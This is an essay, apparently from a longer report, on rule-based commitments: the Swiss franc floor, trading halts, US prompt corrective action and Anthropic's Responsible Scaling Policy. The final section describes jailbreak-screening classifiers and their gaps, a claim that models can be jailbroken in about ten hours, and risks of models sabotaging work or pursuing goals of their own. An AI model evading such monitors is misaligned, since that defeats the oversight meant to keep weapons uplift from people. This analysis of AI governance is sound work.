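Whenever the euro approached 1.20 francs, hedge funds bought euros and sold francs, trusting the bank to stop any further fall, according to an account on CAIA of research by JPMorgan Chase. Their trades helped to hold the limit, but they also meant that the people who trusted the bank most would lose the most if it abandoned the limit.

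### From reassurance to removal

In February 2014 the bank's vice-chairman, Jean-Pierre Danthine, told a Swiss newspaper that inflation would have to rise significantly and the pressure on the franc would have to ease before the bank could drop the limit (investingLive, 2014). The bank dropped it eleven months later, when it was forecasting slightly negative inflation and the pressure had become enormous.

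During 2014 investors came to expect higher interest rates in the United States and lower ones in the euro area. The euro fell against the dollar, and the franc fell with it. Sellers were now pushing the euro toward 1.20 francs largely because the euro was weak, whereas in 2011 the franc had been rising against other currencies generally. The Swiss National Bank (2014) said in mid-December that the franc was still high and that the risk of falling prices had increased, so the renewed pressure on the limit was not clearly a false alarm. The bank said it would continue to enforce the limit "with the utmost determination".

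Within days, a crisis in Russia sent more money into francs. The bank resumed its purchases after a two-year pause and introduced a charge of 0.25 percent a year on large deposits that banks held with it. Its reserves rose from 462.7 billion francs to 495.1 billion in December, according to Bloomberg's *SNB Interventions Boost Currency Reserves to Record High*. After a short lull, the euro weakened again in January because traders expected the European Central Bank to announce large bond purchases within days. Danthine then called the limit a "pillar" of monetary policy. The bank ended the limit three days later, as Treasury & Risk's *When central bankers eat their words* (2015) noted.

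The SNB announced the end of the limit at 9:30 a.m. London time on 15 January 2015, after an extraordinary meeting of its board. It immediately stopped buying euros and raised its charge on deposits to 0.75 percent. For a while, few others were buying euros. Breedon, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Judgment day*, found that automated trading programs made the disruption worse by withdrawing from the market, and that the SNB did not intervene at first.

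The lowest reported price for the euro was 0.8517 francs, a fall of 29 percent, in Daily FT's *Switzerland ends euro minimum exchange rate, cuts interest rate* (2015). *The Swiss decision to discontinue the exchange rate ceiling* (Delivorias, 2015) gives the day's low as 0.97 francs. With so few buyers, the figure probably depends on the trading platform. When London closed, the euro stood at 1.053 francs, down 12.3 percent.

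Currency brokers lost money because they had let clients trade with borrowed funds. A client who put up 2,000 euros and borrowed francs to hold 100,000 euros would have lost about 14,000 euros by the close, and the broker had to recover the remaining 12,000 euros or so from the client or absorb the loss. IG Group and Saxo Bank took large but manageable losses, according to LeapRate's *Algo traders worsened the Swiss Franc crisis of January 15, 2015*. Several smaller brokers went bankrupt, according to the trading site Convex's *2015 Swiss Franc Unpegging Shock*.

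Households abroad with mortgages in francs suffered too, though they had not knowingly bet on the limit. A debt of 100,000 francs, owed by someone who earned euros, rose from about 83,300 euros in the morning to 95,000 by evening. Swissinfo's *Swiss National Bank scraps exchange rate ceiling* reported that Switzerland's largest listed companies lost $100 billion of their market value that day. The central bank lost 23 billion francs over the year.

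### Why the bank gave no warning

Jordan, by then the chairman, said that any guidance "would have invited speculative attacks". If the bank had hinted that it might drop the limit, q would have jumped, and holders of euros would have rushed to sell them at 1.20. The bank would have had to buy them all, because its promise was still in force. At the London closing price, it would then have lost about 12 billion francs on every 100 billion it had spent. Zurbrügg called this subsidizing speculation against the bank.

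A warning would therefore have moved much of the loss from traders and brokers to the Swiss public, which is a legitimate reason not to give one. It would have helped mortgage borrowers less, because few of them could have changed a 20-year loan in a week.

The bank also had to keep reassuring people. In an interview two days after the removal, reported in Swissinfo's *SNB president defends shock move*, Jordan said the board had long discussed the conditions for leaving. One was that diverging policies in other countries might require ever larger purchases, which had happened over the previous two weeks. So the bank had a secret escape clause, and Danthine could not have spoken differently about the limit without giving the decision away. The public could learn nothing from such reassurances, because officials would give them whether they meant to keep the limit or remove it.

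The board considered a weekend announcement, but trading would then have reopened in Australia, which normally handles about 1 percent of daily turnover in francs. On a weekday morning, most banks could react at the same time.

All this assumes that the bank had to abandon the limit. Its chairman said in *Switzerland at the heart of Europe* (Jordan, 2015) that speculation could have doubled the bank's balance sheet within a few months. The bank later estimated that holding the limit through January would have cost 100 billion francs that month, according to Business Recorder. These are the bank's own estimates, and it had an interest in making them large. But its actual purchases support them, since it spent most of its 86 billion francs for 2015 in January, when the limit was in force for only two weeks.

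### The case for another way out

Bernholz (2015), in *The Swiss Experiment*, calls the limit a big success and notes that the bank had to intervene in only about 4 of the 40 months it was in force. On this view, the board gave up too soon, since it had already come through a worse year in 2012. The bank answered that the pressure in 2012 came from a crisis that could pass, while in 2015 American and European interest rates were moving apart, possibly for years. Danthine (2015), in *Swiss monetary policy facts... and fiction*, added that the balance sheet already exceeded 90 percent of a year's national output, and that withdrawing so many francs from circulation later would be risky. Nobody knows how long the bank would have had to keep selling francs to hold the limit.

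Other critics, quoted in the Danish business weekly Økonomisk Ugebrev, thought the bank should have tried very negative interest rates before giving up the limit. The bank raised the charge to 0.75 percent only on the day it gave up the limit. The complaint is fair, but at that rate a holder of francs would have paid only about a fifth of a centime per euro over three months. That might have discouraged people who mostly believed the promise, but it would hardly have stopped anyone who expected to gain four centimes.

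The same arithmetic is an argument against a gradual exit. If the bank had lowered the limit by 1 percent a month, anyone could have sold it euros and bought them back a month later for 1 percent less. To remove that profit, Swiss interest rates would have had to be about 12 percentage points below euro-area rates. If the bank had lowered the limit slowly enough for an interest rate of −0.75 percent to offset the profit, the limit would have taken more than a decade to reach 1.05 francs per euro.

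The critics have a stronger case about the kind of rule the bank chose in 2011. A limit set against a basket of half euros and half dollars would have worked better in 2014. If the euro fell 10 percent against the dollar, the franc could have risen by about 5 percent against the euro and fallen by about 5 percent against the dollar without the bank having to buy foreign currency. After the bank removed the limit, Danthine said that Singapore's system, an undisclosed trading band against several currencies, "deserved closer examination". Zurbrügg ruled out switching from the existing limit to a basket because speculators would have attacked during the change. Together, these positions imply that the bank could have adopted the better rule only at the start.

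The bank therefore kept the limit at exactly 1.20 until the morning it dropped it. It could not loosen the limit openly, because outsiders could have profited from a coming change at its expense. A commitment that can't be loosened openly is likely to be kept in full and then dropped all at once. The Federal Reserve could revise its unemployment threshold in public, and Anthropic could openly rewrite its safety policy in 2026, because neither had promised to trade at a fixed price with anyone who asked.

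The limit spared the board from deciding about the exchange rate every month, and this worked for most of three years. But in mid-December 2014 the board still thought the limit was right, and about five weeks later it had to abandon it in a hurry, before traders concluded that it would have to. A published escape clause would not have solved this, because if the bank had announced in 2011 that it would stop after buying, say, 300 billion francs' worth of euros, speculators would have known how much they had to sell to break the limit. An undisclosed band like Singapore's doesn't give speculators such a target, but it also doesn't give exporters an exchange rate to plan around, which was part of the SNB's reason for adopting the limit.

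## Stock-market trading halts and the duty to act on failing banks

Stock exchanges promise to stop trading, usually for 15 minutes, if share prices fall far enough in a day, whereas the Swiss National Bank had promised to keep trading at a fixed price however many sellers came. The exchanges' halts, known as circuit breakers, are automatic commitments meant to give people time to think. A 1991 American banking law also uses fixed triggers, but to make supervisors act on a failing bank when they would rather wait.

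### The American trading halts

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 percent. A presidential task force concluded that the market had in effect broken down by itself, and that exchanges would do better to plan their pauses in advance. The exchanges adopted the first rule for such pauses a year later. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, says the idea was to let everybody "take a deep breath" and gather information instead of trading in a panic.

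The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and six financial firms, describes the present rule, which dates from 2012. Once a second, a computer compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, with its previous close. A fall of 7 percent stops trading in all American shares and share options for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent closes the markets for the day. The first two halts can each happen only once a day, and not after 3:25 p.m.

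The exchanges took several attempts to arrive at these numbers. They first set the triggers in Dow points, which became smaller percentages as share prices rose. On 27 October 1997 a fall of 350 points, by then only 4.54 percent, halted trading at 2:36 p.m. The Dow had fallen by that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed half an hour later, and the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. The exchanges decided that this had been a false alarm, and that having the two triggers so close together might have added to the selling. They raised the triggers to 10, 20 and 30 percent. On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell about 9 percent and recovered within minutes without setting off a halt, so they lowered the triggers again.

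The 2012 rule had never stopped trading until the COVID-19 pandemic, when it did so four times in ten days.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the 7 percent halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On 16 March the halt came one second after trading opened, before most shares in the index had completed their opening auctions. After the first halt, some people in the industry had wondered whether pausing so early made sense. They considered exempting the first 15 minutes of the day but decided against it, partly because those minutes are often the most volatile and partly because traders were used to the rule.

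The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. Price swings subsided after trading resumed, and every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes after each halt ended. The group's members run the exchanges or trade on them, so they had a stake in the conclusion. Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices neared the trigger and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

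Part of this disagreement is about what the trigger should detect. The danger is a market in which sellers can no longer find buyers, but the trigger measures only how far prices have fallen. In March 2020 investors had good reason to think companies were worth less, so the market may have been working even as prices fell steeply. If Chen is right, all four halts were false alarms, though they did little harm. He would have regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading. That would make the trigger more accurate, but someone would have to judge the evidence in the middle of a crash.

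### Four days in China

After a series of sharp falls in 2015, China introduced its own rule at the start of 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5 percent in either direction, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7 percent, the exchanges closed for the day.

The index reached both triggers on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. After the 15-minute halt, it fell from the first trigger to the second in seven minutes. On 7 January it reached both again within half an hour of the opening, including the 15-minute halt. Investors could therefore trade for less than 15 minutes, apparently the shortest trading day in the history of China's modern stock market, according to DW's *China shares trade suspended* (2016). That night the securities regulator suspended the rule, saying that "the negative effect is bigger than the positive one", as FinanceAsia's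 *China suspends circuit-breaker amid market madness* reported.

Shanghai shares lost 12 percent between the end of December and the evening of 7 January, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. Investors were also worried about China's economy that week, so the rule did not cause the whole fall. But analysts quoted in Reuters' *China suspends market circuit breaker mechanism after stock market rout* (2016) thought the triggers were too low and too close together. The first halt gave anyone who wanted to sell 15 minutes to prepare an order, and a further fall of two percentage points would then stop trading until the next morning. In the United States, the second trigger is six points below the first and brings only another short pause.

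The first trigger, at 5 percent, was also close to the market's normal daily movements. Chinese share prices move more than American ones, so Chen argues that China should have set a wider limit than the United States, but it set a narrower one. The S&P 500 had fallen at least 7 percent during a day only 16 times since 1962, while the Chinese index reached its 5 percent trigger twice in four days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed the move to new prices and contributed to volatility.

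### Why a halt might cause a rush

Traders have long suspected that prices move faster as they near the level that triggers a halt, which they call the magnet effect. One simple explanation is that people who intend to sell do it sooner if they think a halt may stop them. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) showed in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that the effect can arise even if nobody panics and everybody has the same information.

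The model has two groups of investors, who disagree about how fast company profits will grow. The optimists borrow to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford. Without a halt, the share price is an average of what the two groups think a share is worth, weighted by each group's wealth.

Now suppose the market is about to close. Borrowing to hold shares is tolerable as long as the borrower can sell when bad news arrives. A borrower who can't sell might lose everything, so by the time the market closes, the optimists have to sell the shares they bought with borrowed money. Only the pessimists can buy them, so the price falls to what the pessimists think the shares are worth, however little of the wealth they hold.

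In a hypothetical market, optimists value a share at 100 and pessimists value it at 90. If the two groups are equally rich, the price is about 95 without a halt, and a closure lowers it to 90. If the optimists have nine-tenths of the wealth, the price without a halt is about 99, so a closure lowers the price by nine points instead of five. The rule is therefore most disruptive when pessimists are few, a result that surprised the three economists.

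Investors anticipate this. As the price nears the trigger, the optimists start to reduce their borrowing, which pushes the price down further and makes it more volatile. The halt becomes more likely than it would be if the same trigger price had no consequences. This difference in likelihood is negligible far from the trigger, grows as the price approaches it, and disappears at the trigger, because the price would almost certainly have reached it anyway.

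A trading-halt rule changes how often the market falls far enough to trigger it, so a regulator who relies on records from years without the rule will probably set too tight a limit. The regulator might find that the market rarely fell 5 percent in those years and expect halts to be equally rare.

In the 2017 version of the model, a halt could only do harm, because the market had no flaws for it to correct. The market also stays closed until the end of the period, which is more like China's 7 percent rule than a 15-minute pause. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), a halt can help or harm investors overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or out of irrational speculation, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023).

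Other theorists disagree about whether halts help overall. Some argue that a pause lets information spread and so improves prices. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy judges that in most models any stoppage is worse than uninterrupted trading, though in a few, limits on prices can benefit society. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) compare falling markets, where people sell because they expect others to sell, to bank runs. They call the halts meant to contain such selling "ill-understood and understudied".

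### Evidence for and against the rush

Because halts are rare, Chen and his colleagues studied how trading changes as the market approaches one. They used data on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest trigger. As the distance shrank, prices swung more, sharp falls became more likely and trading volume rose. Volatility also rose faster close to the trigger, as the model predicts. However, a market that has lost 5 or 6 percent in a day is usually in turmoil for other reasons, so it is hard to tell how much the prospect of a halt adds.

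The working group found no magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent. It noted that on 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07 percent and then turned back, and that after each of the four halts it fell further without reaching 13 percent. This shows that a nearby trigger does not always pull the market down to it, but it doesn't rule out some extra selling. A study by WFE, the stock exchanges' global industry association, provides more direct evidence from detailed records of orders and trades. Just before the March 2020 halts, traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading rather than rush. On average, selling pressure eased after trading resumed.

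*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* gives a more mixed account of the same four halts. Immediately after each one, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen furthest, and the study concludes that the halts helped steady the market. By contrast, Winkelmann (2025) finds delayed price changes and systematic overshooting in S&P 500 futures, and weighs these drawbacks against the appeal of a simple, transparent rule.

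These findings are easier to reconcile if the rush to sell depends on how much trading time a halt removes. Losing 15 minutes gives an investor little reason to sell early, especially once earlier halts have ended on time. Losing the rest of the day is much worse, and in China the market had to fall only two more percentage points after the first halt for that to happen. No American market has come near the 20 percent trigger for a full-day closure since 2012, so nobody knows how traders would behave close to it.

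### The banking law of 1991

In the 1980s, American supervisors let many insolvent savings banks stay open. Closing a bank forces the public insurance fund to pay its depositors at once, while supervisors who wait can hope that the bank will recover or that a later official will have to deal with it. This is a case of time inconsistency, since the same officials would have agreed beforehand that delay increases the eventual loss.

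Congress responded with prompt corrective action. The U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action* states its purpose as resolving banks' problems "at the least possible long-term loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund". The trigger is a bank's capital, roughly what it owns minus what it owes, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the fund. The table, from GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), lists the capital categories in force that year. Tier 1 capital is the most dependable kind, mainly shareholders' money, and risk-weighted assets count risky loans more heavily than safe ones.

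| Category | Total capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, % of all assets | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10 or more | 6 or more | 5 or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8 or more | 4 or more | 4 or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | below 8 | below 4 | below 4 | Bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
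| Significantly undercapitalized | below 6 | below 3 | below 3 | Tighter restrictions; supervisors can have managers dismissed |
| Critically undercapitalized | – | – | 2 or less, on a stricter measure | Supervisors must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank must pass all three tests to count as well or adequately capitalized. Supervisors may also downgrade a bank they find unsafe, after giving it a chance to be heard. The law therefore sets a deadline for action but lets them act earlier.

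### What happened to 569 banks

In the law's early years, the number of undercapitalized banks fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, according to a 2007 GAO review, which attributed the decline partly to a strong economy. The number rose again during the financial crisis. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, 223 were still undercapitalized or on the official list of problem banks, and 46 had merged or dissolved at little or no cost to the fund. Only the remaining 30 were open, adequately capitalized and off the list.

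All 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, only slightly less than the 29.1 percent for 25 other banks that failed without crossing a trigger. In principle, a bank closed while it still has capital of 2 percent should cost the fund nothing. Some of the loss must have come from selling assets in a crisis, but such large losses suggest that many of these banks were worth far less than their accounts showed.

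Capital is a lagging indicator because it changes only after the trouble it is supposed to reveal. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 8, and borrowers stop paying on loans worth 10. Until the bank records a loss, it still reports capital of 8 and looks healthy. If it then writes off 6, its capital falls to 2 out of 94, or about 2.1 percent. The bank has dropped from well capitalized to significantly undercapitalized in one step and is almost due for closure. Many banks skipped categories like this. About 40 percent of the 270 were already in one of the two lowest categories when they first triggered the procedure, and nearly half were undercapitalized for no more than two quarters before they failed.

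Other figures gave earlier warning. In early 2007, overdue and similarly troubled loans made up 1.29 percent of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 0.64 percent at healthy ones. A year later the figures were 4.54 and 1.25 percent. In GAO's statistical model, a one-standard-deviation increase in bad loans raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8 to 7.8 percent, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the concentration of its lending in a few sectors raised it to 3.7 percent. Low earnings, few easily sold securities and reliance on unstable deposits were also warning signs.

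Supervisors had put more than four-fifths of the failed banks GAO checked on a watch list, typically 631 days before the failure. But of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement order or informal demand until their last 180 days. The share fell to about 22 percent for later failures. Many supervisors still waited where the law left the timing to them. This is a good argument for a mandatory trigger, but it also shows that the existing trigger had changed little about how supervisors acted before a bank reached it.

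GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers tied to specific unsafe practices, adding a measure of risk to the capital categories, and raising capital requirements. Of 29 experts it surveyed, 23 wanted to change the procedure, and almost all who gave an opinion thought a trigger based on loan quality would improve it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, feared that triggers not based on capital would have more unintended consequences. In the 1990s regulators had tried to build a measure of loan concentration into the capital rules but could not find one that was reliable enough.

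The FDIC also objected that the review covered an unusually bad period. GAO answered that the procedure matters most in such periods. That seems the right way to judge a safeguard against bank failures, although a rule that works poorly in a crash may still do some good in an ordinary recession.

### The case that the law helped

GAO found that the fund's losses, as a share of a failed bank's assets, were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that had gone through the procedure, after adjusting for their condition before they failed. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison group had only 25 banks, so a real saving of that size would have been hard to detect. The calculation also leaves out any bank that raised capital early and never crossed a trigger. FDIC officials said that banks often hold extra capital to avoid mandatory action.

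Regulators also valued the 90-day deadline. It gives possible buyers time to examine a failing bank, and FDIC officials said that this brought higher bids. Regulators said that state supervisors often face heavy pressure to let a local bank survive, and that the law gives them the authority to close it and a procedure to follow. These are the regulators' own opinions, but the one about state supervisors is the closest thing in the review to direct support for the idea that a fixed rule protects officials from pressure.

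The protection was weaker for large banks. During the crisis the government used emergency powers to support some of them, because it feared their failure would damage the whole financial system. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital are more likely than small ones to get help or extra time.

### One trigger too near, the other too late

China's stock exchanges set the trigger for trading halts so close to ordinary price movements that the rule interrupted trading during a bad week and then made the week worse. American banking law requires regulators to act on a measure of a bank's condition that often changes only when little can be done. GAO describes the choice between an early and a late trigger as one between false alarms and missed triggers.

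A false alarm that stops trading for 15 minutes does limited harm, so American exchanges can accept a crude measure. A closed bank is hard to reopen, and early signs are not strong enough to justify closing one. In early 2008, GAO's model put the average chance of failure over the next year at about 20 percent for banks that later failed without crossing a trigger, and at 3 percent for healthy banks. If those estimates were accurate, about four out of five banks with a 20 percent score would have survived the year. Such a score would be a good reason to stop a bank from paying dividends or making more risky loans, but not to close it.

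Both rules attach mild responses to early triggers and severe responses to later ones. This works only if the triggers are far enough apart for someone to use the time between them. The Chinese index went from one trigger to the next in seven minutes, and many banks crossed several triggers at once.

Trading halts and the duty to act on failing banks can also help cause the events that trigger them. Some people told GAO that investors avoid putting money into a troubled bank because a closure would wipe them out, which makes it harder for the bank to escape closure. But triggers can also encourage early preparation, as when banks hold spare capital. AI companies nearing a capability threshold could respond in either way.

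The two triggers differ most in who supplies the measurement. Anyone can see when a share index has fallen 7 percent. A bank, however, reports its own capital each quarter, and managers who want to stay out of the lower categories have a reason to delay admitting that a loan has gone bad. Extra triggers based on bad loans would give earlier warning, but they would rely partly on the same managers' reports.

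The 1991 law also told regulators to set numerical standards for banks' loan quality and earnings, so that they would have to act before a bank's capital fell. In 1994 Congress gave them wide discretion over how and when to use these powers, and GAO later found that regulators had seldom used them.

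## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, the company itself would test its models, decide whether one had crossed a danger threshold, build the safeguards and judge whether they were good enough. American banks also report the capital figures that can get them closed, but regulators do the closing. Published policies that link the capabilities of a company's most advanced models to required safeguards are called frontier safety frameworks. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to GovAI.

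### The promise in versions 1 and 2

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which covered both misuse by customers and theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. The company described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what models several generations away would need. If the next level's safeguards were not ready before a model reached the threshold for them, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

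The policy's escape clause was in a footnote. Version 1 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a malicious developer moving so carelessly that it threatened a global catastrophe AI could help to prevent. Version 2, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then put serious effort into persuading the American government to regulate. The first exception would hardly ever apply, but the second could apply whenever a less careful rival neared a threshold, which is also when a pause would hurt Anthropic most.

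Version 1 also prescribed the testing in detail. Anthropic had to test every three months and leave a safety margin, so that a model would not reach a threshold until Anthropic had scaled it up about sixfold. After a year, Anthropic reported four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had changed some of the prescribed tasks without changing the policy. Some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and the tests in one area could not establish the sixfold margin. These lapses do not seem to have been dangerous. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance.

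In version 2, Anthropic therefore extended the testing interval from three months to six and replaced the preset tests with a general duty to show that a model was still far from the threshold. It also downgraded one trigger, a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help, to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing instead of stronger safeguards. The Federal Reserve had drawn the same distinction when it called its unemployment figure a threshold and not a trigger. Anthropic had sensible reasons, since preset tests go out of date quickly and the three-month schedule had left teams too little time to improve them, but each change left more to the judgment of the company's own staff.

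### The third safety level, May 2025

Only one threshold in the first two versions of the policy led Anthropic to raise its safety level. It covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic put the level 3 safeguards into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

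According to Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, the company felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the model's risk was low. It had not established that the model was that dangerous, but doubt was enough to trigger the response. This was the intent of version 2, which required evidence that a model was safe rather than evidence that it was dangerous.

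Anthropic had published a plan for the safeguards seven months earlier, with four layers:

- rules giving different customers different access, after checks on who they were
- classifiers, which are AI models that screen requests and answers as they pass and can block them
- slower monitoring that looks for suspicious patterns in past use
- a procedure for finding and closing new jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions

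Karnofsky calls the defense against jailbreaks a partial success for the policy as a forcing function. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes that researchers prioritized the classifiers used in this defense largely because the policy required such protection. Engineers in several departments also had to fit the classifiers into the products and keep them cheap and fast. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, rule on exemptions, and persuade the firms that resell Anthropic's models to run the same checks. Many of these people were busy and had their own ideas about what was dangerous, but a public goal backed by the leadership gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky has a stake in the policy's reputation, but he also admits that he isn't sure the goal deserved all the effort, which makes his account easier to believe.

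How much protection that effort gave the company is disputed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky that someone could still jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours' work, which is very little for anyone seriously trying to build a biological weapon. He added that he had spent only about five hours thinking about the subject and might be wrong. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It rated the weapons risk somewhat worse as a result, though still no higher than "low". A month later it announced that it had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could have supported work on biological weapons, as McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*.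 This suggests that there probably are people for the classifiers to stop.

On 14 May 2025, days before activating level 3, Anthropic narrowed the level's security requirements by amending a footnote that listed the thieves it did not have to protect its weights against. The list had previously named only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled engineer working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 extended it to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway.

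That is a reasonable argument, but Anthropic accepted it in the same month it had to meet the standard. Karnofsky reports that staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required that even a technical expert with authorized access be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company turned out to have. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met without its most laborious new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its network. The approaching deadline therefore seems likely to have influenced the amendment. Schelling expected people who want to back away from a promise to look for a new interpretation of it, and Anthropic reinterpreted the required response rather than its trigger.

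### What the tests could not settle

Anthropic had wanted the thresholds to prompt action by governments and rivals as well as guide its own conduct. If a model crossed one, the company would take them the evidence. This part of the plan failed. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model has clearly come near a threshold but nobody can say whether it has crossed it.

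Biology was the main example. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick, easy tests it could run, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests weren't realistic enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a large randomized trial with real laboratory work. Its results were also ambiguous, and by the time such a study finishes, the company has more powerful models than the one studied. In February 2026, nine months after the activation, Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

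The alarm of May 2025 may therefore have been false. Anthropic could tolerate this because it could add the safeguards at a reasonable cost and keep selling the model, but the alarm was much less useful for convincing anyone else. A government is unlikely to restrict a whole industry because one company can't show that its model is safe. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where they can't show that a model is safe but can't show that it is dangerous either. He thinks he and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, were wrong in 2023 to imagine a single line that a company would cross early enough to prevent harm and late enough to persuade the world.

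### Pressure to leave the next line uncrossed

The commitments attached to the next thresholds were much harder to keep. One threshold concerned models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program to develop weapons, and another concerned models that could dramatically accelerate AI research. Staff generally understood that level 4 would mean protecting the weights against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching these capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection by then, except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that nobody can currently achieve the strictest of RAND's security levels, which is one step further up.

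So the forcing function stopped working. People had known what to build for level 3 and roughly when. For level 4, according to Karnofsky, they could either try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or make ordinary gradual improvements and hope the deadline would not arrive soon.

The testing suffered as well. Declaring a threshold crossed would have obliged the company to stop or slow down unilaterally, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". There was similar pressure to say the safeguards were on schedule. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions because of it. This is the testimony of one person, who was arguing for a change in the policy, and nobody has checked it against the company's internal records. But it is embarrassing for an employee to publish, and it is the best direct evidence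 from the AI industry that a commitment can move pressure from the decision to the measurement.

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The case had to explain how Anthropic had dealt with the danger that the model might pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Being unable to rule out a danger had been enough to trigger the activation of May 2025, but it was not enough in February 2026.

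The inconsistency did little harm here, because Anthropic had promised to write sabotage risk reports for such models anyway, and it published one for Opus 4.6 the same day. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced version 2's two thresholds for automated research with a single threshold, set at the level of the higher one.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support the company's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research.

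### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. Its main change was separating what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep safeguards at least as strong as those of level 3, whatever its rivals did. The tougher demands, including security against state-backed theft, became recommendations for the industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. The new version also dropped the general promise to pause.

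Two kinds of document partly replaced it. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable, and the company will publicly grade its progress towards them. The goals are not binding, though Anthropic says it will try not to weaken them merely because it cannot reach them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, sets out how dangerous the company thinks its models are, including some that only its own staff use. If Anthropic goes ahead with highly dangerous work partly because rivals would do it anyway, it must use the report to compare itself with those rivals and describe what it did to raise the alarm. In that case, the report needs approval from both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the board.

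Anthropic must have an outside expert review a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated research, and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Karnofsky defends requiring review this late by arguing that hardly anyone has experience with such reviews and that few organizations are both expert and free of ties to Anthropic. He hoped that promising to accept review later would push the company to start practicing immediately.

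An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors, as worded in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
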